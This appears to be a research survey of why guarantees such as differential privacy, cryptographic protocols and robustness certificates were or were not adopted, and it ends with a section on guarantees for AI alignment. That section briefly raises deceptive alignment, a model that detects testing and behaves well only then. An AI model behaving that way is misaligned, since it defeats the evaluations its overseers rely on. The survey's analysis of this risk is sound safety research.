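Lack of demand seems to matter most, partly because the threat model is weak. A spammer trying to get past a filter can write a new message instead of making a small change to an old one, so the filter's owner gains little from a certified radius. Regulation has created little demand outside aviation. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass an assessment, but Szyller says the best evidence a developer can usually offer is that some attacks failed. If assessors accept that evidence, developers have little reason to give up accuracy for a proof.

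Supporters of certification can reply that it solved the problem that prompted it. Carlini and Wagner could break a defence by inventing a better attack, but no attack can break a correct certificate within its threat model. People can still publish defences without proofs, so false claims about defences have not ended, but certification gives researchers a reliable minimum to compare defences against. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the argument that partial protection is better than none, but think the risk of false confidence outweighs it.

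The case for certification is strongest for small networks in safety-critical equipment. An aircraft's sensors supply a handful of numbers with known limits, so engineers can state what the network must do across a whole region of inputs, rather than only within a tiny radius of each test case. The network is small enough to check completely, and a regulator can require the check. Verifying ACAS Xu also produced a specific input on which the advice was inconsistent, which gave the designers something to fix.

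## Cryptographic protocols in deployed machine learning

Cryptographic protocols mostly guard against the organisation that runs the server, whereas robustness certificates protect against someone who alters a model's input. With these protocols, people can use their phones to help train a model, look up a caller or check which model produced a reply without trusting that organisation. Protocols for simple operations, such as adding numbers and looking things up, already run on ordinary phones. Protocols for a whole language model are possible, but they take dozens to tens of thousands of times as much computing as running the model normally.

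### What a cryptographic proof establishes

Consider a simple cipher that keeps only the last three digits of every number. The secret key is 37. To encrypt the digit 2, a phone picks a random number, say 512, and a small random error, say 3. It computes

512 × 37 + 100 × 2 + 3 = 19,147

and sends the pair (512, 147). Anyone with the key can subtract 512 × 37, which leaves 203, and round to the nearest hundred to recover the 2.

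An attacker could break this version by trying all 1,000 keys, so real versions use a list of hundreds or thousands of secret numbers. To find them, the attacker has to learn a hidden linear rule from examples whose labels contain small errors. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors, and nobody has found a fast way to solve it, even on a quantum computer. Valiant had shown that good ciphers make some functions unlearnable. This cipher uses the link in the other direction, because its security depends on a function that seems to be unlearnable.

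The belief that learning with errors is hard is a hardness assumption. The security proof is a reduction, which turns any successful attack on the cipher into a solution to the hard problem. Suppose somebody had a program that could tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 2 with 60% accuracy. They could use it like this:

1. Take many pairs (a, b) in which b is either a × key plus a small error or completely random, without knowing which.
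2. Toss a coin for each pair, add 0 or 200 to b accordingly, and ask the program which it was.
3. If the program is right half the time, the pairs were random, since a random number hides whatever one adds to it. If it is right 60% of the time, the pairs came from the key.

Telling the two kinds of pair apart is essentially as hard as finding the key, so breaking the cipher means solving the learning problem.

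A cryptographic security proof covers every feasible attack, including ones nobody has thought of, but only if the computational problem it relies on is hard. Such hardness assumptions can be wrong. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard ones, though deployed cryptography does not rely on either. Differential privacy needs no hardness assumption, so its guarantees hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

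Engineers also have to choose a key length, usually by estimating how long the best known attack would take. According to *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, Apple's caller-lookup feature requires 128-bit security even against quantum computers, which means the best known attack would need roughly 2^128 steps.

### Secure aggregation

Google trains its phone keyboard by federated learning, in which a server combines the model changes that many phones send it. The server needs only the total of these changes, but a single phone's change can reveal what its owner typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), by Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google, describes a way to hide each phone's change from the server.

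Suppose three phones hold the numbers 5, 8 and 2, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random mask between 0 and 99. One phone adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.

| Phone | Number | A–B mask | A–C mask | B–C mask | Message to server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +37 | +61 | | 3 |
| B | 8 | −37 | | +20 | 91 |
| C | 2 | | −61 | −20 | 21 |
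| Total | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the phone's true number. Real changes contain millions of numbers, so each pair of phones agrees on a short secret seed and expands it into a long list of masks. The security proof is again a reduction, showing that a server that learned more than the total could be turned into a program that breaks the seed agreement or distinguishes the expanded masks from truly random ones.

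Phones often lose their connection. If C disappears before sending its message, the server gets 3 + 91 = 94 instead of 13, because C's masks no longer cancel. Each phone therefore splits the secret behind its masks into shares in advance and gives one to every other phone. A large enough group can rebuild the secret from its shares, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The remaining phones send the server their shares of C's secret, and the server subtracts the leftover masks, 61 + 20 = 81, from 94 to get 13.

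But if C's message was only late, the server can now remove the masks from 21 and read the 2. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had each phone add a second, personal mask and split that into shares too. The other phones reveal their shares of C's paired masks if C dropped out, or their shares of its personal mask if C stayed, but never both.

That is enough against an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. A malicious server might tell some phones that C had dropped out and others that it had stayed, to collect shares of both of C's masks. A high threshold prevents this from working. Suppose the server secretly controls 33 of 100 phones, and rebuilding either mask takes 67 shares. The 67 honest phones give one share each and the other 33 give two, for a total of 133, one short of the 134 needed to rebuild both masks. A malicious server could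 also invent phones, so this version needs a trusted way to check that each phone is real. *Private Aggregation from Fewer Anonymous Messages* (2019) notes that practical systems typically assume an honest-but-curious server.

In two settings that Bonawitz and colleagues analyzed, the protocol less than doubles the data a phone sends compared with sending it unprotected. The factor is 1.73 with 1,024 phones and about a million 16-bit numbers from each, and 1.98 with 16,384 phones and about 17 million numbers from each. Google has used secure aggregation to train some of its keyboard models, and *Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning in Flower* (2022) brought it to an open-source framework.

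The protocol hides everything except the total, but the total can still reveal a lot about individual phones. A language model's update has separate entries for each word, so if only one phone typed a rare word, the total shows that somebody did. The server can also estimate the contribution of a phone that took part in only one of two rounds by subtracting one round's total from the other's, as an attacker could with the hospital's patient counts. In 2021 Maximilian Lam and colleagues recovered individual updates by working out which phones had taken part in each of many rounds. Adding differentially private noise to the total limits these leaks. Hiding the updates also makes it harder to spot a phone that submits a malicious one, a problem that *ScionFL* (2022) addresses.

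### Homomorphic encryption and private lookup

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. In the simple cipher above, (512, 147) encrypts 2 and (281, 695) encrypts 3. A server can add the pairs to get (793, 842) without knowing the key. Subtracting 793 × 37 from 842 leaves 501, which rounds to 5. The server can also multiply an encrypted number by a number it knows, since that is repeated addition.

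These two operations are enough for a private lookup. To fetch the third of four records, a phone sends encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each record by the matching encrypted digit and adds the results, which gives an encryption of the third record. The server has to process every record, because skipping one would require information about which one the phone requested.

Apple uses homomorphic encryption for private lookups. With Live Caller ID Lookup, an iPhone can query a server about an unknown number without revealing the number. Enhanced Visual Search recognises landmarks in a user's photographs by comparing an encrypted description of each picture with an index on Apple's servers, which never hold the decryption key. Searching the whole index would be slow, so the phone reveals which part to search. It hides its real requests among fake ones and sends them all through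 a relay that conceals where they came from.

Many people want the same protection for a whole language model. *lets talk about ai and end to end encryption* (2025), a cryptographer's blog post, describes how companies are adding AI assistants to private messaging. An assistant on a server normally has to read those messages in plain text.

In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-billion-parameter model on an encrypted 128-token prompt. One pass through the model took 366.4 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. Without encryption, the same chip can do the roughly two trillion arithmetic operations in the pass in about a hundredth of a second, so encryption makes the pass tens of thousands of times slower.

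There are several reasons for the slowdown:

- The small errors grow with every multiplication, so the server must regularly "refresh" the encrypted numbers, which is slow.
- The encryption scheme supports only addition, multiplication and reordering. The model's other functions, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, need polynomial approximations. These are accurate only within a limited range, so Fan and colleagues added safety margins and checks for unusual prompts.
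- Encrypted data take up far more space. *Cachemir* (2026), which generates text under encryption, packs 32,768 numbers into a ciphertext that can take up about 29 megabytes. At 16 bits each, the same numbers would take 66 kilobytes.

*TurboFHE* (2026) reports that spreading a different encrypted version of the same model over eight graphics processors makes it about six times faster. With the same speedup, Fan and colleagues' example would still take about a minute per pass, and generating a reply takes one pass per token. Other protocols split the computation between the client and one or more servers, but they exchange large amounts of data throughout and often assume that the parties don't collude.

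### Proofs that a stated model produced a reply

Encryption can hide a prompt from a server, but it doesn't show that the server ran the right model. A provider could save money by answering with a smaller one, and its customers might not notice. To rule this out, a provider can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's weights and attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing anything about the weights.

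Checking such a proof can be much easier than repeating the computation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. Suppose a server reports that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, a wrong C passes this test with probability at most 1/p. The server must commit to C before it learns r, or it could construct a wrong C that passes. Modern proof systems extend this idea to a whole model, and the checker doesn't have to handle the matrices.

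The largest model tested so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves this model's output in zero knowledge. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Producing the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. The only earlier proof for the same model took much longer, at 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

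*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system whose proofs cover every token of a reply, including the random choices made during generation. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds, or 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and cost 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. A FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, although an optional setting checks every token against a looser standard.

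Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, because floating-point results can vary slightly with the hardware and the order of operations. The guarantee covers the provider's replies only if the provider serves that version. On a standard text, Sable's integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

Checking a random sample of the computation takes much less work than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests on a seven-billion-parameter model in which a full proof with an older system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds. The paper's own method took about six milliseconds to commit to the computation and then revealed the values along a sampled path through the network. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes spot checks that work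 with the original floating-point model. The default settings let a provider skip just under half of the computation in every reply without being caught. Stricter settings need more samples, and the computation needed for proving grows roughly in proportion.

None of these proofs shows that the committed model is good. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to a nominally huge model whose weights are mostly zeros or follow simple patterns. The provider can then run it with little compute and still produce valid proofs.

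### Attested hardware

For large models, companies have mostly chosen secure chips over encrypted computation. The best-known example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. When a server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it together with a new encryption key for that server.
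3. The phone checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprint matches approved, published software.
4. The phone encrypts its request with the server's key, so only a server running that software can read it.

This signed statement is called an attestation. The model then runs on unencrypted data inside the protected machine, at close to normal speed. The table compares the measured overhead of each method. The methods do different jobs, so the one with the least overhead can't always replace the others.

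| Method | Purpose | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Hide each phone's update | Up to 17 million numbers per phone | Up to 1.98 times as much data |
| Homomorphic encryption (Fan and colleagues) | Hide the prompt | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 366 seconds per pass |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Prove which model replied | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 72–94 times the computing |
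| Attested hardware (cited by Song) | Hide the prompt and identify the software | H100 | 2.9–15.4% lower throughput |

The overhead is low because security depends partly on assumptions about companies and equipment. Users have to believe that the chip maker's keys are still secret, that the firmware has no serious flaws and that nobody can read the data by tampering with the machine. The encryption and signatures also rely on the usual hardness assumptions.

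Trusted execution environments can fail. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, including some of the keys that sign attestations. Someone with a signing key can make a fake machine pass attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a user's privacy depends partly on who controls the data centre.

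That became more important in June 2026, when Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the protections provided by NVIDIA, Intel and Google hardware. Apple requires attestations from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak user data, and keeps a permanent ledger of every machine. Apple also says it does not rely solely on the chips' protections to stop side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

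Apple publishes the software for Private Cloud Compute so that outsiders can inspect it. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, traced how the service uses a relay and one-time tokens to separate requests from users' identities. They also used the service to build a chatbot, which Apple had never offered. The security firm Trail of Bits praised the design in *PCC* (2024) but pointed out that Apple could not keep its promise to retain no user data if it trained models on the requests, because models retain information about their training data. Apple describes the service only as a way to run models.

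### Why simple operations came first

Apple and Google adopted private lookup and secure aggregation for their privacy guarantees. Neither protocol makes a product faster or more accurate, but a company that never holds readable data can't expose it in a breach or hand it over to a court. The adversary is easy to identify because it is the company's own server.

Both protocols also avoid the calculations that are slow under encryption. Adding masked numbers takes no more work than adding ordinary ones, and a lookup needs little beyond addition and multiplication by known numbers. A language model is harder to run under encryption because it performs billions of multiplications, with other functions in between. Attested hardware can run the model almost unchanged, so customers who want privacy have little reason to wait for encrypted computation.

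Proofs of inference may find a market sooner, because providers don't have to prove every reply. If proving a reply takes 72 times as much computing as generating it, proving a random 1% of replies raises a provider's total computing by 72%. The provider must commit to all its replies before learning which ones it has to prove. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable, a start-up that sells such proofs, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, though its published speeds were still early test results.

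### Failures at the edges of the proofs

In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that CKKS, the encryption scheme that Fan and colleagues use, can leak its secret key. Its security theorem remains true, but the original proof did not cover an attacker who sees decrypted results. CKKS results are approximate and still contain some of the small random errors. In the simple cipher, this would be like publishing 501 instead of 5. The server already has the pair (793, 842), so it could subtract 501 from 842 to find that 793 × key must end in 341, and 37 is the only key that fits. A user can prevent the attack by keeping the results private or by adding more noise before sharing them.

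Proof systems have a similar weakness in their arithmetic. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so the checker treats two numbers that differ by exactly that prime as equal. A dishonest provider could use this to alter the computation and still pass every check. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on the size of every number. One of the forgeries in Solberg's tests changed every token that a small model generated, and would have passed if one of those limits had been slightly looser.

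Programmers can also leave out a step that the security proof requires. Many systems replace the checker's random choices with a hash of everything the prover has committed to. In 2022 Trail of Bits disclosed a group of flaws called Frozen Heart. Several programs had left public values out of the hash, so attackers could forge proofs of false statements.

FlashProve's developers reduced this risk by using the proof assistant Lean to check the protocol's security theorems and a slow reference verifier. But Pogorelec reports that they don't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs. The program that produces the proofs isn't formally verified. A bug there shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could reveal the weights. In May 2026, Apple published its approach to formally verifying its main cryptographic library.

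Side channels are harder to eliminate because they lie outside most protocols' threat models, and Fan and colleagues exclude them explicitly. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that often identified the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of its data packets. A missing proof can also leak information. Song points out that when the integer and original models disagree, a provider may be unable to prove an honest reply, and that each such failure depends on hidden calculations inside the model. Over enough requests, an observer could learn about those calculations from the pattern of failures.

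## What separated the guarantees that were adopted from those that were not

Google, Apple and the US Census Bureau have relied on theorems about privacy and cryptography in systems that serve millions of people. Users of boosted trees and Adam mostly ignore the theorems behind them, and few developers use PAC-Bayes bounds or robustness certificates at all. Five conditions explain most of this difference. An organisation is likely to adopt a guarantee for what it promises when:

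1. The designer can make the theorem's assumptions true, for example by adding noise or choosing a key, and doesn't have to hope that the data obey them.
2. The theorem limits the quantity that people care about.
3. No cheaper measurement gives the same assurance.
4. The cost in accuracy, computing and staff time is bearable.
5. Someone with the power to insist on the guarantee does so.

A method that spreads because it works well needs none of these. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes a recent example. The best learning rate (the overall step size in training) usually changes with a network's width, the number of units in each layer. Theorists studied networks of infinite width and worked out how to rescale the learning rate so that the best setting stays nearly the same at every width. Engineers can now tune a small model, which takes less compute, and reuse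 its settings on a large one. The theory concerns a limit that no real network reaches and doesn't fully explain how well the method works, but engineers use the method because they can see the results.

### Scoring the six cases

| Case | Designer controls the assumptions | Limits what people care about | No cheaper measurement | Bearable cost | Powerful demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
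| Boosting | No | No | No | Yes | No | Adopted for its performance |
| Adaptive optimizers | No | No | No | Yes | No | Adopted for their performance |
| PAC-Bayes bounds | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Little used |
| Differential privacy | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Adopted for its guarantee, mostly by large organisations |
| Robustness certification | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Little used |
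| Cryptographic protocols | Mostly | Yes | Yes | For simple operations | Partly | Adopted for their guarantee in simple operations |

Several entries are debatable. With PAC-Bayes, the developer chooses the prior and can draw the training sample at random, but can't ensure that future cases come from the same source. Cryptographers choose the keys and the randomness, but they can't guarantee that learning with errors is hard, so they rely on the many failed attempts to solve it. That assumption is still better supported than the assumption that one's own data are i.i.d., because every failed attack is evidence for everyone who uses the problem.

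Control over the assumptions can't be essential, though, because almost everyone relies on held-out sets, which also need i.i.d. data. Attested hardware also depends on things its users don't control. Such control makes a guarantee more attractive, but people will give it up for an alternative that needs far fewer resources.

Practitioners can easily measure error on held-out data, which better explains the neglect of PAC-Bayes. The blog post *The Cult of Universality in Statistical Learning Theory* describes an engineer who has heard that error bounds are vacuous on realistic problems and skips them to look for something useful in the rest of the article. A reader from industry commented that cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, "works great".

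The post attributes the problem to bounds that must hold for every distribution, and gives an example of a rule that combines a linear classifier with a memorised list of the training examples the classifier gets wrong. If a new case lies within a tiny distance of a memorised example, the rule copies that example's label. Otherwise it uses the linear classifier. On smoothly distributed data, new cases almost never fall that close, so the rule performs about as well as the linear classifier alone. But it can fit any training set perfectly, so the usual measures of complexity are huge and the bound is vacuous. Testing on a held-out set would show at once that the rule and the linear classifier are about equally good.

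### Certification and the limits of testing

Robustness certification looks like a counterexample to the conditions for adoption. Certificates have hardly been adopted, even though tests can't replace them, because auditing a model by attacking it "assumes you're the best attacker", as Szyller puts it.

When there is no good test, users want a proof only if it answers their question. Most certificates don't, because real attackers can make larger changes than the certificates cover. Certifiable models are also less accurate. The table entries are "rarely" rather than "never" because small networks in aircraft are an exception.

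### Weak settings and strong reputations

The Census Bureau and others adopted differential privacy with settings that give only weak formal guarantees. One explanation, from Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci's *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025), is that companies advertise differential privacy to improve their image, sometimes without disclosing their settings, and that the result is often "privacy theater".

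Epsilon is only one of five choices an organisation must make to use differential privacy. The others are which data sets to protect, whose data count as one unit, which variables the protection covers and which mathematical standard to use. By varying these choices, researchers have produced more than 200 variants of the definition. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (Amin and Vassilvitskii, 2024) traces the difficulty to the theory's focus on worst cases. To apply the definition, engineers have to answer some of the messy questions about privacy that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

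Some deployments of differential privacy may owe more to the theorem's reputation than to its content. But reputation doesn't explain the census well, since the added noise brought the Census Bureau a lawsuit and years of complaints. The Bureau also relied on the theorem to add up privacy losses across its tables. When auditors refuted the privacy claim of one training method, its developers began fixing the code, whereas most users of Adam kept using it after its convergence proof failed.

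### When a cost is bearable

The census is also the hardest case for the condition that a guarantee must take a manageable amount of work to adopt. According to Schneider and colleagues, a large team needed more than five years to apply differential privacy to a questionnaire with seven questions. If we call that manageable only because the Bureau completed it, the condition can't explain why the Bureau adopted the guarantee.

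Comparing projects within one company avoids this circularity. Google trains its keyboard models with differential privacy, but it has not announced doing so for its leading language models. The company and the theorem are the same, but differential privacy appears to reduce performance more in large language models, judging by VaultGemma's low scores.

Outside machine learning, *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (Kotti, Gousios and Spinellis, 2022) surveyed researchers who had written highly cited and award-winning papers on software engineering. The two main obstacles to adoption were a lack of funding and solutions whose costs outweighed their benefits.

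Organisations also compare a guarantee with easier alternatives, including ones that measure nothing. Schneider and colleagues list access controls, data-use agreements and deletion policies among the alternatives that firms find easier to deploy than anonymization. None of these limits what an unknown future attacker could infer from a published table, but many firms consider them good enough. The condition about easier measurement should therefore cover any easier safeguard that the people in charge will accept.

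### Who has to insist

The demand for RAPPOR, Google's system for collecting browser settings privately, came from inside the company, not from a regulator. Internal demand makes it hard to test the condition that someone with power must insist on the guarantee, because someone with authority approves every product. The condition is meaningful only if the person who insists is not the engineer who wants to build the system. Google's rule that new Gboard models must have differential privacy meets that standard, because it applies even to teams that might prefer a more accurate model.

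The Commerce Department's 2026 ban on noise in statistics is the clearest evidence that power affects which guarantees are adopted. As it stands, the order rules out differential privacy for the 2030 census, although neither the theorem nor the Census Bureau's ability to apply it has changed.

### Practice leads and theory follows

One rival explanation is that engineers discover what works and theorists explain it later. LeCun takes this view in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, and adds that demanding proofs can do harm. He argues that researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, in favour of methods with proofs, because neural networks had no guarantee of convergence. If he is right, the lack of a guarantee delayed the most successful method in the field.

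Database research offers some support. In *Database Metatheory*, Papadimitriou (1995) observes that most database products use the simplest methods for stopping simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other. Theorists had proved strict limits on what more elaborate methods could achieve, but Papadimitriou strongly suspects that these proofs only justified the engineers' choices afterwards rather than guiding them.

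Even in cryptography, practice was sometimes ahead of theory. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, recalls leaving MIT for IBM to teach theory to practitioners, and finding them working on problems that theorists had never heard of. One example was Kerberos, a system for proving users' identities over a network, which was created at MIT without help from any of its cryptographers.

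Rogaway and Mihir Bellare then looked for theorems about the tools that engineers already used. One was CBC-MAC, a standard way to compute a short tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message. It builds the tag from a block cipher, which scrambles n bits at a time. With Joe Kilian, they proved that if an attacker sees the tags of q messages, each m blocks long, the chance of forging a new tag exceeds the chance of breaking the cipher by at most

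2m²q² / 2ⁿ

Suppose the attacker sees a billion messages (about 2³⁰) of one kilobyte each, and the cipher works on 128 bits. Each message has 64, or 2⁶, blocks, so the limit is 2 × 2¹² × 2⁶⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion. The proof requires all messages to have the same length. CBC-MAC was already in wide use before the theorem, but the theorem gave engineers a limit on how much an attacker gains from seeing more messages, which years of use could not provide.

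The idea that practice leads theory therefore best fits methods whose results people can see. An engineer can tell whether a telescope magnifies or a network classifies well and improve it by trial and error. A weak cipher's output looks as random as a strong one's, so trial and error gives little warning of failure. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens cryptography before Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy and the invention of public-key methods to alchemy. Differential privacy followed a similar course. Survey researchers had used randomised answers since 1965, but nobody could add up the privacy loss from many such releases until theorists defined that loss in 2006.

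### A few large organisations decide

Another explanation is that adoption depended less on a guarantee's merits than on the preferences of a few employers. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) cites a survey that found at least 42 reported deployments of differential privacy, nearly two decades after its invention. Schneider and colleagues say large-scale use is still confined to narrow domains and well-funded institutions. The best-known cryptographic deployments also come from Google and Apple. On this view, different guarantees would have been adopted if a handful of managers had hired different researchers.

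This is partly true, and the Commerce Department's order shows how much one decision can matter. But large organisations don't adopt every guarantee they have the resources for, as Google's different treatment of its keyboard and its language models suggests. And differential privacy would favour large organisations regardless of who managed them, because the same amount of noise distorts results less when the data covers more people.

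### Theory as advice on what to try

John Langford, who helped develop PAC-Bayes bounds, gives a more modest account of what theory is for in the blog post *Use of Learning Theory*. He reports that several people have told him theory is "only useful for getting papers published", and he concedes that in many papers the algorithm clearly came first and the authors added a proof to impress reviewers.

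Langford still finds theory useful in its "crudest forms", before anyone writes code. It helps him decide whether a problem needs machine learning at all, whether the learner must explore by trying actions and seeing what happens, and which model to use. A flexible model suits a problem with few features and many examples, and a simple model suits one with many features and little data. Theory gives a rough idea of what "few" and "many" mean. He adds that algorithms designed with theory in mind can need less tuning, which helps users who aren't experts.

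Huggins gives a similar example. In statistical theory, error bounds usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. A team that pays to double its labelled data should expect the bound to fall by about 29%, not by half. The team can use this rate to plan a budget even if it doesn't believe the exact bound. Rahimi also asks for theory of this kind in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He calls the field's problem one of teaching and wants simple theorems and experiments that newcomers can learn from.

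Langford's account explains boosting and AdaGrad better than the five conditions do, because the conditions don't predict which methods will perform well. It also fits sharpness-aware minimization, which uses an idea from a PAC-Bayes bound but not the bound itself. It can't explain why a census would add noise to its data. Advice about model size can still be useful when the theorem behind it is wrong by a factor of ten, but a privacy budget with the same error can expose people's private information.

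### Six cases chosen in hindsight

The five conditions were fitted to six cases whose outcomes were already known, which is a serious weakness. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, so it isn't hard to find a set of conditions that separates two successes from four other cases. The two successes, differential privacy and cryptographic protocols, also both protect secrets, so the simpler rule that people adopt proofs about secrecy fits the table equally well.

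Fully encrypted language models offer secrecy that many customers want, but hardly anyone uses them because they are far too slow. This example and the private training of leading language models count against the simpler rule and favour including overhead among the conditions for adoption. However, both examples come from the same small group of cases.

Studies that choose a whole problem before looking at the outcomes are better evidence. Medvedev (2022), in *Theoretical analysis of edit distance algorithms*, surveyed the theory of one classic problem. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and biologists use it to compare DNA. Two algorithms that came out of theoretical analysis are in wide use:

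- Needleman–Wunsch fills in a table with one cell for each pair of positions, which takes time proportional to n² for strings of length n.
- Doubling banded alignment fills in only the cells near the diagonal, which takes time proportional to kn if the edit distance is k. This is much faster when the strings are similar. A program that uses it compares two sequences of a million letters in 1.1 seconds if they differ by 1%, and in 30 seconds if they differ by 40%.

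Medvedev found that none of the algorithms designed since then to improve a theoretical measure has been relevant in practice. The "Four Russians" method for computing edit distance has the best worst-case running time, proportional to n²/log² n, but in tests on strings of about 262,000 letters it was only about five times faster than Needleman–Wunsch, and slower than methods that make better use of the processor.

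This record fits the account that users adopt methods for their performance. Users can time a program, so they don't need a theorem to know it is fast. But the survey can't test the five conditions, because nobody in it needed a guarantee. None of the studies discussed here runs a proper test, which would list every guarantee that theorists proposed in some field, score each one without knowing whether it was adopted, and then count the adoptions.

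### What would have happened otherwise

It is also hard to know what practitioners would have done without a theorem. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked research executives at 76 large American manufacturers a similar question. They estimated that, without recent academic research, about 11% of their new products from 1975 to 1985 would have appeared at least a year later, or not at all. The figure was 27% for drugs and 1% for oil. For the products and processes that depended on research in this way, they estimated an average delay of nine years or more.

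These figures are executives' guesses about their own companies, and they cover all academic research, of which theorems are a small part. Looser measures give much higher figures. Kellogg Insight reports that Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones found that the vast majority of scientific research contributed to patented inventions. Such a contribution may be very indirect and doesn't mean that the inventor relied on the result, so even Adam's false theorem might count as a success by this standard.

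### Missing failures and long delays

Failed attempts to use a guarantee are rarely documented. Nanayakkara and colleagues built a prototype registry of differential privacy deployments and showed it to 16 practitioners, who liked the idea but worried about the effort and risk of publishing their choices. An organisation that tried differential privacy and gave up has even less reason to publish. The known cases therefore probably make adoption look easier than it is.

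Some guarantees that appear to have failed may only be slow to reach practice. Mansfield found an average delay of about seven years between academic research and a product, but he excluded research more than 15 years old, which lowers the average. In *What Next*, the database researcher Jim Gray put the usual delay at ten years. Studies reviewed by Kotti and colleagues found delays of up to 15 or 20 years in software engineering, and *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) cites delays of 20 years or more for research on how people use computers.

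Papadimitriou's own survey shows the risk of judging too early whether a theoretical idea will be adopted. In 1995 he called the lack of products with recursive queries, such as a search for all of a person's ancestors, perhaps the major disappointment of database theory. Recursive queries entered the standard database language, SQL, four years later, and most major databases now support them.

Differential privacy was adopted unusually quickly, with its first large deployment coming only two years after the 2006 definition. Boosting took eleven years to go from Schapire's 1990 theorem to the Viola–Jones face detector. Reluplex dates from 2017 and the tight version of randomized smoothing from 2019, so by these standards certification still has time to spread, especially if researchers can certify larger changes to the input. More time is less likely to help PAC-Bayes bounds, because testing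 on held-out data will still be easy.

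## The guarantees proposed for AI alignment

An AI system is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend, even in situations they didn't foresee. The theorems behind the six cases bound quantities such as a classifier's error or the privacy loss from a release. A guarantee of alignment would have to bound the probability of serious harm in every situation a system encounters in use, including harm from the later effects of its actions. Nobody has proved such a theorem for a general-purpose AI system. Researchers have proved results about simplified versions of the problem and proposed ways to build systems to which stronger theorems would apply.

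### Why testing is not enough

Developers mostly rely on tests. If n independent trials produce no serious failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that a system fails at most once in a billion tasks therefore takes about three billion trials without a failure. Even at that rate, a system that performs a million tasks a day would fail about once every three years.

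The calculation also depends on the i.i.d. assumption. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this assumption could fail. Powerful AI may change the world it operates in, so later tasks would differ from the tests. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Certificates for language-model judges depend on the same assumption.

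Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory in general, although bridge engineers had the advantage of measurable loads and materials.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems with three components:

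- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

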